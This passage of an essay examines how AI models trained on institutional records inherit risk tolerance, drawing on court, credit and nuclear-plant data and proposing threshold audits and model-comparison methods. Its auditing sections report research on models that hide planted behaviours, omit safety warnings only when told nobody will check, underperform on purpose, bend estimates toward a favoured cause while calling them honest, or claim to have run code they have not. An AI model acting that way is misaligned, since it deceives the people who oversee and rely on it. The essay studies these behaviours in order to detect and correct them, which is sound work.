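*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) applied the lens model to language models and real institutions. The study used 1,000 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case as a profile of 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether the case involved a delay or a problem with access to a lawyer. Ten models then decided each case from its profile.

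Weller and Barkett gave each model a prompt and estimated its weights from its answers. They did not train any of these models on the court's rulings, so the study measures how closely existing models resemble an institution and how far instructions can move them, not what a model inherits through training.

Without guidance, the similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither price nor scores on general benchmarks predicted which models would be close. Weller and Barkett then told the models the court's policy, as estimated from its past rulings, by describing each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. Eight of the ten models moved towards the court, and the improvement was statistically significant for three that had started further away:

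| Model | Similarity without guidance | Similarity with the policy stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 |

In another condition, the researchers showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 0.76, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started at 0.84, fell by 0.35. Feedback about an institution's preferences can therefore make a good match worse.

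The models that weighed the cues more like the court also reached its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.85. However, the regression on the court's own rulings captures only part of its reasoning. Given one case with a violation and one without, it ranks them correctly about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 45 features leave out much of what the judges considered. GPT-5.4-mini may also have had an advantage because it had coded the features that it later judged.

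The high scores don't show where the resemblance came from. The court publishes its rulings, so the models may have read many of them in pretraining, along with textbooks that explain them. Weller and Barkett suggest that models can learn legal doctrine this way because it is stable and public. A compressor company's waivers are neither stable nor public, so a base model would have much less information to draw on.

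### What the German credit labels record

Weller and Barkett repeated the test with five of the models on a well-known set of 1,000 German consumer loans. Each loan has 20 attributes, including the borrower's savings, job and housing, and a label of "good" or "bad". The researchers treated the labels as the bank's decisions about who was creditworthy.

The models hardly resembled this supposed policy. On a balanced sample of 600 loans, their similarity to it ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, and it never exceeded 0.21 even after the researchers stated the policy. The models were right 44 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for a regression on the same attributes. They also differed in leniency, and comparing weights alone would have missed nearly all of this difference. DeepSeek-v3.2 classified 5.5 percent of the borrowers as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini classified 68 percent as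 good, but their similarity scores were only 0.06 apart.

But the labels record whether borrowers complied with their credit contracts, not what the bank decided, according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). This is the corrected version of the data, whose history the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced in 2019. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the bank had found everyone in the data creditworthy and given them a loan. Because the bank made the same decision in all 1,000 cases, no regression can estimate the weights behind its decisions.

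Weller and Barkett estimated how well each attribute predicted repayment among people the bank had already approved. The low similarity scores mean that the models were poor at predicting who would repay a loan in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. They are not evidence that the models departed from the bank's policy or that the policy was unusually hard to copy. Only the court's data contain an institution's decisions, so comparing the court with the bank cannot support Weller and Barkett's suggestion that models follow settled norms more readily than contested ones.

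The 70 percent share of good loans is misleading too, because the dataset's compilers deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank normally had. When Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast that it was approving fewer people than this historical rate, it classified 99.5 percent of the borrowers as good. They reasonably treated this as a malfunction, although the bank had approved everyone in the sample.

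The correction also changes how the results on discrimination should be read. Weller and Barkett measured the share of a decision-maker's total weight that fell on *protected attributes*, such as sex and nationality, which anti-discrimination law covers. The supposed bank policy gave 0.16 to sex and marital status and 0.13 to being a foreign worker. Because these figures describe repayment, they cannot show that loan officers discriminated. If the bank had demanded more from foreign workers than from Germans, the foreign workers who got loans would probably have been especially reliable, and this discrimination would have made being a foreign worker look like a sign of good credit.

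When the researchers stated the supposed policy, the models' decisions shifted toward the parts that looked like ordinary credit risk, but barely changed or shifted away from the parts about protected groups. The average share of weight on the borrower's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the share on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The share on sex and marital status stayed nearly flat. The share on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, including from 0.15 to 0.03 in Claude Haiku 4.5, and stayed the same in the fifth.

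Weller and Barkett suggest that safety training may have taught the models not to use such attributes, or that the models may be poor at adopting an arbitrary policy. Some of the decline may also be arithmetic, because the shares are relative and a larger weight on the checking account leaves less for everything else.

Errors in the older data may also have confused the models. The popular 1994 release reverses the code for foreign workers, so more than 95 percent of the German bank's borrowers appear to be foreign workers. It also uses the same code for single men and for women who are married, separated or divorced, which makes it impossible to recover the borrower's sex. A regression gives the same predictions whether "1" means foreign or German, but a language model's predictions can depend on the wording. Weller and Barkett cite the 1994 release. If they used its descriptions, the models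 received false information about which borrowers were foreign workers.

The models' explanations did not reliably reflect their decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 described foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, although the regression showed that the attribute had little weight in its decisions. Someone who checked only its explanations would have suspected more discrimination than its decisions contained. Explanations could just as well understate a factor that strongly affects decisions, which would be more dangerous if that factor were a delivery date.

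Even if models resist weighting nationality in loan decisions, that is weak evidence that they would resist approving dangerous valves. Public text contains many statements that nationality should not affect a loan, but very few about how slow a particular valve is allowed to be. An institution's risk tolerance is also much harder to recognize as objectionable when it consists of plausible technical judgments.

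### Nuclear plants that learn from their own screening

Engineering organizations train models on their own past judgments, and the clearest cases come from nuclear power. Workers at a plant write a *condition report* whenever they notice something wrong. *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, estimates that a typical American plant receives 10,000 or more of these reports a year, about anything from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe reactor condition. Senior staff decide how serious each one is and who should deal with it, and their judgments may vary with their experience. The utility Xcel developed machine learning models to make this screening more accurate and consistent.

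EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the electric power industry's research institute, explains how to build a system that screens a nuclear plant's reports. The plant gathers tens of thousands of old reports and separates the information staff had when they screened them from details added later. It then identifies the fields that record the staff's decisions and trains models to predict those decisions. EPRI describes the historical data as "the source of all knowledge" for the system.

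This procedure is close to what the compressor company would do with its waivers. The model is trained to predict what the screeners decided, so it is scored as correct when it repeats a judgment that later turned out to be wrong. The later information must be removed from the model's inputs because it won't be available when a new report arrives. The plant could still use that information to correct the old labels, but predicting the original decisions doesn't require this correction.

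EPRI recommends comparing the system with human screeners instead of expecting perfection. Based on anecdotal experience, it estimates that humans are 95 to 99 percent accurate for most decisions. The comparison is sensible for judging ordinary mistakes, but a blind spot that the screeners share would not lower their accuracy figure.

A model can also have high overall accuracy and still misclassify the most serious reports. According to EPRI, reports usually split about 80, 19 and 1 percent across severity levels. A model that misclassified every report in the rarest, most serious group and got the rest right would be 99 percent accurate, which is at the top of the human range. At a plant with 10,000 reports a year, it would misclassify about 100 of the most serious ones.

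Some of the risk tolerance in these systems comes from a setting that people choose. The model gives each prediction a confidence score, and the plant lets it decide alone only above a threshold. EPRI derives the threshold that saves the most money:

cost of a wrong decision / (value of a correct decision + cost of a wrong decision).

In EPRI's example, automating a report correctly saves $100 and a mistake costs $2,400, so the threshold is 2,400/2,500, or 96 percent. The result depends heavily on what the plant counts as a cost. EPRI lists equipment failures and repeated events among the possible consequences, but says estimates usually include only direct costs, such as reclassifying a report or assigning work badly. If one mistake in 1,000 led to a $10 million failure, that would add $10,000 to the average cost of a mistake and raise the threshold to 99.2 percent. EPRI advises plants not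 to start at the calculated threshold, partly because models' confidence scores are almost always miscalibrated.

EPRI warns that the condition reports used as training data contain many inaccuracies and inconsistencies, especially near decision boundaries, where one screener might call a problem minor and another significant. These borderline cases also reveal the most about an institution's risk tolerance. A model could average out random differences between screeners, but not a gradual drift towards leniency.

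One utility in EPRI's guide built a model to screen reports for failures that fall under a federal maintenance rule. The model sorted reports into "no" and "indeterminate", and it initially performed well enough to automate about 40 percent of these determinations. Engineers first saw its answers as labels on their usual review page, so they could give feedback. This limits the harm from a bad prediction, but an engineer who sees "no" beside a report may look at it less carefully, which would make the feedback a less independent check on the model.

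Idaho National Laboratory has developed a similar system. *MIRACLE*, by Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues, describes software that predicts whether a report concerns a "condition adverse to quality", the industry's term for a deficiency that could affect safety or operations, and attaches a confidence score. They report that it performs 5 percent better than other products. In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Al Rashdan says the system evaluates reports using what it learned from its training sets. The article criticizes manual screening as subjective and prone to error, but the training sets may well contain the results of that screening.

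NVIDIA trained its ChipNeMo models on internal chip-design documents and code, then tested how well they answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts and summarized bug reports. Those tests measure skill at the work, and a model could do well on them however cautious or risky its design advice was. No published measurement from a nuclear plant or a chip designer seems to show whether a model trained on its records tolerates the same hazards as its staff.

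### Training on approvals and training on incidents

The data sets in these cases look alike, since each pairs a description with a label. The labels mean quite different things, as the confusion over the German loans illustrates:

| Records | What the label shows | What a model can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| St George's applications | The selectors' grading | Whom the selectors preferred | How rejected applicants would have done |
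| German loans | Whether the borrower complied with the contract | Who repaid after the bank approved them | The people the bank refused |
| Nuclear condition reports | The severity that staff assigned | How staff judged problems | Whether they were right |
| Nuclear event reports | What happened in events serious enough to report | What serious events look like | Problems that operators resolved quietly |

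Suppose a plant has 200 old reports of slightly leaking pump seals. Staff classified all the leaks as minor, but six of the pumps failed within a year. A model trained on the classifications would confidently label such leaks minor, while one trained on the failures would estimate a 3 percent chance of breakdown within a year. If the rate for other minor reports is only 0.3 percent, the second model's estimates would reveal a hazard that the staff overlooked.

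Outcome data can also mislead a model, because outcomes depend on what people did about the problem. If staff had recognized another kind of leak as dangerous and always repaired it within a day, none of those pumps would have failed, and a model trained on failures would learn that this leak is harmless. If the plant then relied on the model and stopped the urgent repairs, the pumps would start to fail. The developer needs to include the repairs in the data, but if nobody ever left such a leak alone, the archive still can't show what would have happened without the repairs.

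Serious incidents are also rare. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) analyzes formal event reports from several Chinese nuclear plants and notes that such data are inherently scarce. It acknowledges that the reports may underrepresent near misses and brief misunderstandings that operators resolved before they became reportable. A plant could learn about a weakness from these events without suffering an accident. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2024) addresses a related difficulty in finding events that could threaten a reactor's safety during a shutdown. Most reports describe other kinds of events, which biases conventional models trained on the full set.

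Incident data also depend partly on the institution's judgment, because somebody has to decide whether an event is worth reporting and how to classify it. A plant whose staff had come to see small leaks as normal might file few reports about them, and a model trained on its incident data would then treat the lack of reports as a sign of safety. Routine measurements are better evidence, as they were for the shuttle's O-rings.

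A model trained on incidents could be safer than one trained on approvals and still predict the institution's decisions poorly. A company needs outcome records to predict whether a valve will fail, but it needs approval records to predict what its board will decide. No published study seems to have trained the same model separately on an engineering institution's approvals and its later incidents, then compared how much risk each version accepts.

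### Why a match does not reveal its cause

When a deployed model decides as its institution would, the match may come from the records, from leanings the base model already had, or from the way people use the model. The decisions alone are not enough to tell these causes apart. GPT-5.4-mini closely resembled the European court without being trained to, and GPT-5.4-nano came to resemble it after a change of prompt. If a company had fine-tuned either model on the court's rulings and tested it only afterward, it could easily have credited the training with a resemblance that already existed or that came from the prompt.

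People can also write a risk tolerance into a model's instructions without thinking of it as one. *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that sorts reports into safety events and others. Its developers prompted the model rather than training it on past classifications. After reviewing false alarms, they changed the prompt to explain that potential harm might not be enough to make a report a safety event if the likelihood of harm was "very small". With this prompt, the model classified 78.9 percent of reports correctly and found 89.3 percent of the safety events.

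The prompt gave no number for "very small". The developers decided that the model should disregard some risks, but its earlier training determined which ones. Plant staff who saw the system dismiss a hazard might blame the plant's old records, although the model was never trained on them.

Suppose the compressor company's trained model approves 80 percent of a set of difficult cases, the same share as the board. The base model approves 65 percent of them when given the company's review form and 40 percent when given a plain question. The form then raises the approval rate by 25 percentage points, and training on the archive raises it by at most 15. Those 15 points might come from training on engineering paperwork in general rather than on this company's archive. No such comparison has been published for any of the deployed systems described here.

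The separation becomes harder the longer a system is in use. After 1982, St George's had no independent first-stage panel decisions to compare with its program's. A nuclear plant that automates part of its screening will accumulate reports that only a model has classified. If the plant later trains a new model on the whole archive, some of the labels will be the old model's predictions, stored in the same fields as staff decisions.

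## How an inherited tolerance could be detected and corrected

Developers usually test a trained model by holding back part of the data and counting how often the model gives the recorded answer. For the compressor company, the recorded answers are the board's decisions, so the model scores higher when it repeats the board's mistakes.

### Why a test built from the archive can miss the problem

In an invented example, the company holds back 200 waiver decisions from training, and the board got 20 of them wrong because it never considered two valves failing together. The trained model repeats all 20 mistakes and agrees with the board on 171 of the other 180 cases. The base model catches 12 of the 20 mistakes and decides 165 of the other 180 correctly.

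| Scored against | Trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| The board's decisions | 191 of 200 (95.5%) | 173 of 200 (86.5%) |
| The correct decisions | 171 of 200 (85.5%) | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |

The company would conclude that training had improved the model by nine percentage points, when it had made the model three points worse.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a similar case in radiology. AI assistance seemed to help people when researchers scored their answers against a data set's original labels. Scored against the consensus of independent radiologists, the same answers showed only a small benefit that could have been due to chance. The paper attributes the difference to labels that experts dispute, and does not find that the AI and the labels shared an error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of answer key can create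 an apparent benefit, but it isn't a case of an inherited blind spot.

Using another AI system as the grader may not help. *JABER* (2026) notes that AI judges with the same training data, prompts or criteria can make similar errors, so their agreement may reflect a shared bias. A second model trained on the compressor archive would probably grade the first one's reviews favorably. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a related concern about companies that sell training data and also run private leaderboards. It simulates two such companies whose annotators work on both the training data and the leaderboards, and assumes that the companies act in good faith and keep the test questions secret.

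The company needs answers from outside the archive, such as bench tests, later inspections or the judgment of engineers who have never worked there. Engineers from the same industry may share its blind spots, so some test cases should come from accident reports in other industries.

### A threshold audit, step by step

An auditor can measure a model's risk tolerance by giving it waiver requests that are identical except for the stated chance of failure, and finding the chance at which it switches from approving to refusing. Comparing cue weights under the lens model doesn't measure this overall level of tolerance.

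The figures in this example are invented. The request has the same stakes as the twenty-first compressor, and the company's written risk standard allows at most a 1 percent chance of an accident in the first year. The auditor submits the request 100 times at each level of risk.

| Stated chance of failure | Approvals by the base model | Approvals by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 100 |
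| 0.25% | 84 | 99 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 97 |
| 1% | 15 | 90 |
| 2% | 3 | 73 |
| 4% | 0 | 50 |
| 8% | 0 | 18 |

The base model switches at 0.5 percent and the trained model at 4 percent. With 100 answers per level, an approval rate of 50 percent is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the trained model's switching point is between roughly 3 and 5 percent. The auditor also gives the requests to five outside engineers, whose switching points range from 0.4 to 2 percent, with a median of 0.8.

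The trained model therefore accepts eight times as much risk as the base model, five times as much as the typical outside engineer and four times as much as the written standard. The first comparison shows that training changed the model, and the other two suggest that the change made it worse. If the trained model had switched at 1 percent, training would have moved it to the company's standard, and there would be little to correct. If both models had switched at 4 percent, the trained model would still be too lenient, but the archive would not be the cause.

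The wording of a single request could skew the result, so the auditor should repeat the test with several cases and formats. The company's own review form is worth including because Dubiński and colleagues' models often misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data.

The auditor should also submit files that contain test results but no probability, and ask each model to estimate the probability. A trained model that estimates 0.1 percent when the tests suggest 3 percent has a different problem from one that estimates the risk correctly and accepts it. Neither these files nor those that state the probability do much to reveal a blind spot. A model given the overall risk doesn't have to notice the hazard itself, and an auditor who has also overlooked the second valve will leave it out of the file.

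### When a model's own values look inherited

A model's estimate of a risk can depend on which outcome it favors. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimate should send the donation to the good cause about half the time.

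Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58 percent of the time. In one run, the good cause required an estimate below 40 million spots. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while its summarized reasoning kept describing the estimates as honest.

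These models had not learned this tendency from any company's archive, but it could easily confound a threshold audit. Suppose a compressor is going to a hospital that urgently needs it. A model that gives weight to the patients' needs might estimate a lower chance of failure and approve the unit, which would look just like the board's habit of relaxing its threshold before a delivery date.

An auditor could use matched prompts, as Betley and colleagues did, to check whether a bias came from the archive. The auditor gives the base model and the trained model the same test results, once for a hospital and once for an amusement park. If the base model estimates a 2 percent chance of failure for the hospital and 3 percent for the park, and the trained model gives the same two figures, the gap was there before training. The archive is a plausible cause only if the gap changes. A model with no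 gap may still be prone to this kind of bias, because it may have no preference about which customer gets the compressor.

Values can also distort the grading. The same researchers asked coding agents to score answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled with the names of more capable models. Telling the agents to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. An auditor who uses an AI grader should therefore remove any sign of which model wrote a review.

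### Why the model's own account is poor evidence

Asking the model how much risk it accepts would take much less work. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well such answers predict behavior. They measured how often models did things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and how this varied between situations. Then they asked each model to predict its own rates. The study covered nine evaluations and models from six laboratories.

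The correlation between the models' predictions of their own behavior and their actual behavior was only 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. It rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed each model the exact test items. But asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well, at 0.28, and the average behavior of other models was a much better predictor, at 0.53. The predictions seemed to reflect how AI assistants tend to behave and very little about each model in particular. They were also flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for the models themselves than for AI agents in general.

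A general picture of AI assistants would leave out a tolerance inherited from one company. In a more encouraging earlier experiment, models that Betley's team had fine-tuned on risky choices could describe their new preference. Those models had learned a single preference from consistent examples, which may be easier to describe than habits learned from a messy archive. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models got better at narrow self-predictions, but the training changed the behavior they were supposed to predict.

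Researchers can train a model to give better reports about itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest home. They trained a single add-on that makes any of these copies describe its own behavior. They then attached the add-on to models that had not been used to train it.

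The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviors that they were trained not to admit. An AI investigator identified the behavior 59 percent of the time with the add-on, compared with 53 percent with the next best tool. On another model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 related habits but never the hidden goal behind them. Similarly, it might reveal that the compressor company's model approves slow valves, but not that the model has become more tolerant of risk in general.

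### Searching for changes nobody predicted

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built those 56 models for *AuditBench* to compare auditing tools. Their investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, questions a model, then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 percent with the best tool, which has another model write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

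Models trained on documents that described a behavior were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. An archive of waivers is more like the examples, because it shows a board's approvals and doesn't describe what the model will do. But the compressor company's model has not been trained to conceal its behavior, which should make it easier to audit.

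An auditor who has the base model can compare it with the model trained on the institution's records. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such comparisons. Both models answer the same groups of prompts. One AI system reads a sample of the answers and describes a difference between the models. A second system then tries to use that description to tell which model wrote answers it has not seen. If it can't do this reliably, the procedure discards the description.

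To test the method, the researchers prompted one copy of a model to have a personality trait. The method identified the trait in every run, and on average it did so in 65 percent of the prompt groups about other traits. It also found side effects in models altered with other researchers' techniques. After ten factual edits, including one about the capital of Albania, a model drifted into talking about Albania and the Soviet Union and became more willing to justify harm. A standard yes-or-no test had shown almost no change.

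The results depend on the prompts. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the method found roughly ten differences with prompts about people and other named subjects, but none with prompts about personality. The compressor company would need to include waiver requests in its prompts, because a general set of questions could easily miss a change that affects only those requests.

Two papers suggest that comparing two models can be simple or very sensitive. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences works about as well as a method that examines the models' internals. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible next words. These can reveal the effects of fine-tuning even when the models' answers look the same and the text is unrelated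 to the changed behavior.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior but allow only a small share of its weights to change. A model that already has the behavior should learn from these examples faster than one that does not.

One test model left out warnings about obvious dangers, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish it from a control model that always gave warnings. After fine-tuning on 450 examples with 5 percent of the weights free to change, it left out warnings much more often than the control did. The fine-tuning method also worked on a habit developers had not planted, Qwen3.6's tendency to claim it has run code when it hasn't.

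This method has a confounder for the compressor company, whose model has read thousands of waivers and might learn quickly from lenient examples just because it knows the format. A copy trained on the same files with the decisions shuffled would be a fairer control than the base model. The test model with the missing warnings is also a reason to extend the threshold audit by telling the model in half the requests that an engineer will check its answer and in the other half that nobody will.

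### Screening the archive before training

It would be better to detect an inherited tolerance before training the model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the side effects of training data that looked harmless but changed a model's favorite animal, leader or place. Keyword searches and GPT-4o detected nothing, which is unsurprising because the researchers had already removed examples that seemed related to the favorites.

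Their own method runs the data through the untrained model and averages the internal activity it produces. They add this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions, as a rough simulation of training. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Share of answers naming | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
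| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were good, but the method badly underestimated the change for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. The researchers also reported the best result from a range of settings, and a company would not know which setting to pick before training its model.

*Persona vectors* describes a similar technique that flags data sets, or even single examples, likely to produce an unwanted trait. In the paper's own experiments, the technique predicted well which data sets would produce which traits. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts whether fine-tuning will make a model broadly misaligned. It concludes that forecasts need to improve before developers can rely on them to select training data.

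The compressor company could start without machine learning. Its lenient decisions are visible in its records, so an analyst could list every approved valve by date, with its opening time and the inspections the board required. The list would show drift if the conditions shrank from two pages for the first valve to "accept as before" for the last, but it would not show a hazard that no file mentions.

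The methods differ most in what an auditor must have before starting, and in how much their developers report about false alarms:

| Method | What the auditor needs first | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold audit | The base model, outside experts and a suspicion about risk | No published test on an institution's model |
| Trained self-reports (Shenoy and colleagues) | Many copies of the base model with known behaviors | High. In one test, 33% of answers from models that underperformed on purpose admitted it, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that did not. |
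| AI investigator (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Access to the model | The success rate cannot show them, because every model had a planted behavior |
| Comparison before and after training (Pope and colleagues) | The base model and relevant prompts | A statistical correction aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported |
| Limited fine-tuning (Kane and colleagues) | Access to the weights and examples of the suspected behavior | No rates reported |
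| Simulated training (Wang and colleagues) | The data, the base model and questions about the suspected behavior | No general rate reported |

False alarms matter because most models a company checks may be fine. When set to flag 1 percent of harmless models, the auditing agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) caught about half of the models fine-tuned for harmful purposes.

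For risk tolerance, I expect the threshold audit to be the most useful of these methods, because it measures the tolerance itself. Comparing the model before and after training is a good supplement, since it can find changes nobody thought to test for.

### Corrections that researchers have tested

The simplest correction is to stop training earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that during fine-tuning on insecure code, broad misbehavior typically appeared after 93 percent of the training progress, and stopping early could avoid it in 71 percent of cases. During fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, it appeared after about 39 percent, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the model's performance on the task.

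The difference is that bad medical advice is very close to the behavior the researchers were measuring. Stopping training early could still keep a model that had learned to give such advice from becoming dishonest in general. Early stopping might also keep the compressor company's model from giving careless advice about backups or tires. But the company should not expect it to make the model stricter about valves, because approving slow valves is the task the model is learning.

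*Persona vectors* describes another option, in which developers identify the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a trait and add it during fine-tuning. This limited the change in the model's personality and preserved its general abilities better. Like inoculation prompting, it requires the developer to name the unwanted trait beforehand. Excessive risk tolerance is easy to name, but a blind spot, such as forgetting that the second valve can freeze, is hard to name unless somebody has already noticed it.

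### Changing what the archive teaches

Other proposed corrections would change the records. The arguments for them come from accident cases and from how training works, not from trials on a company's archive.

The company could add what happened after each approval, so that an entry reads "accepted; inspection after six months found a worn valve seat" instead of just "accepted". But if the developer trains the model to output the board's decision, the desired answer for that entry is still "accept". The developer would have to correct that answer or train the model to predict the inspection result as a separate task. Neither change would supply outcomes for the units the board refused.

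Dissent such as Boisjoly's memo presents the same difficulty, because a model trained to output the approval learns to read objections and approve anyway. It would be better to train the model to write the best case against a waiver, and name the rejected alternatives, before it recommends anything. Many files will not contain an objection, so the developer will sometimes need an outside engineer to write one.

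Expired waivers are easier to deal with. The developer could add "valid for Unit 1 only, with monthly inspections" at the start of the first compressor waiver. Brandes's questions about where and for how long a decision holds would be a useful checklist. The label needs to be next to the decision, because training programs often cut long documents into pieces. Later waivers that cite the first one should carry a note that its conditions no longer apply.

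A program could also label many deviations automatically by comparing each valve's opening time with the specification. A label such as "Deviation: 0.7 seconds, limit 0.5" would mark the approval as an exception. The model might learn to be strict only when it sees the label, so the developer should run the threshold audit on requests with and without it. The program also could not label a hazard that has no written limit.

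The most cautious proposal is to train the model on manuals, drawings and test reports, and keep the approvals in a searchable store. Staff can then correct or delete a waiver without retraining the model, and an auditor can ask the same question with and without the retrieved files to see how much they change the answer. But a search for slow valves would return twenty approvals, and the model might follow them as readily as if it had learned them in training. The search program should at least show which waivers have expired and include any refusals. The model would also miss some of what the company wanted it to learn, such as an experienced reviewer's sense of which test results look wrong.

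Of these proposals, keeping approvals out of training looks like the best first step for decisions that could get someone killed, mainly because it is the easiest to reverse. For routine paperwork, it may not be worth the loss of skill.

### When the tolerance is worth keeping

All of these corrections make sense only if the board's tolerance is a mistake. The institution may have learned that tolerance from hard experience, and a model without it could be worse at the job.

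Suppose the compressor company's laboratory tests valves under much harsher conditions than customers do, so that a reported failure rate of 4 percent means about 0.8 percent in service. The board knows this and approves. A model that has learned the same adjustment would switch at a stated 4 percent, and the threshold audit would make it look four times too lenient. If the developer then lowered its switching point to a stated 1 percent, the model would refuse any unit with a real risk above 0.2 percent, which is five times stricter than the written standard.

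The auditor can check for this by changing the source of the number. If the request is based on 40 out of 1,000 identical valves failing in customers' first year of use, there is no laboratory estimate to adjust. A model that learned the adjustment should now refuse, while one that is just tolerant of risk would still approve. Changing the source would also catch a model that wrongly applies the adjustment to other laboratories' figures.

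Refusing a waiver can also be dangerous, because the customer may run an older compressor for another six weeks, and it may be more likely to fail than the new one. Outside engineers who see only the waiver request would lack this information, and so would the base model. The base model's switching point of 0.5 percent reflects its general training and is not a safety standard.

An institution can also be stricter than its written rules. For example, if a frozen valve once injured someone at a company, the company's reviewers may refuse designs that the specification allows. A correction that pulls the model back towards the base model would remove this caution along with the faults it inherited.

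The company should therefore have to justify its tolerance. Inspection records that outside engineers find convincing are a good reason to keep it, much better than twenty years of approvals without an accident. The people who work beside the compressor should also have a say in the limit, because evidence about valves can't settle how much danger is acceptable to them.

Once the company has settled on a limit, it can write the number into the model's instructions instead of leaving the model to infer it from old waivers. It would still need to repeat the threshold audit afterwards, because in Foster and Rawski's experiment, models given only instructions fell well short of matching the firms' priorities.
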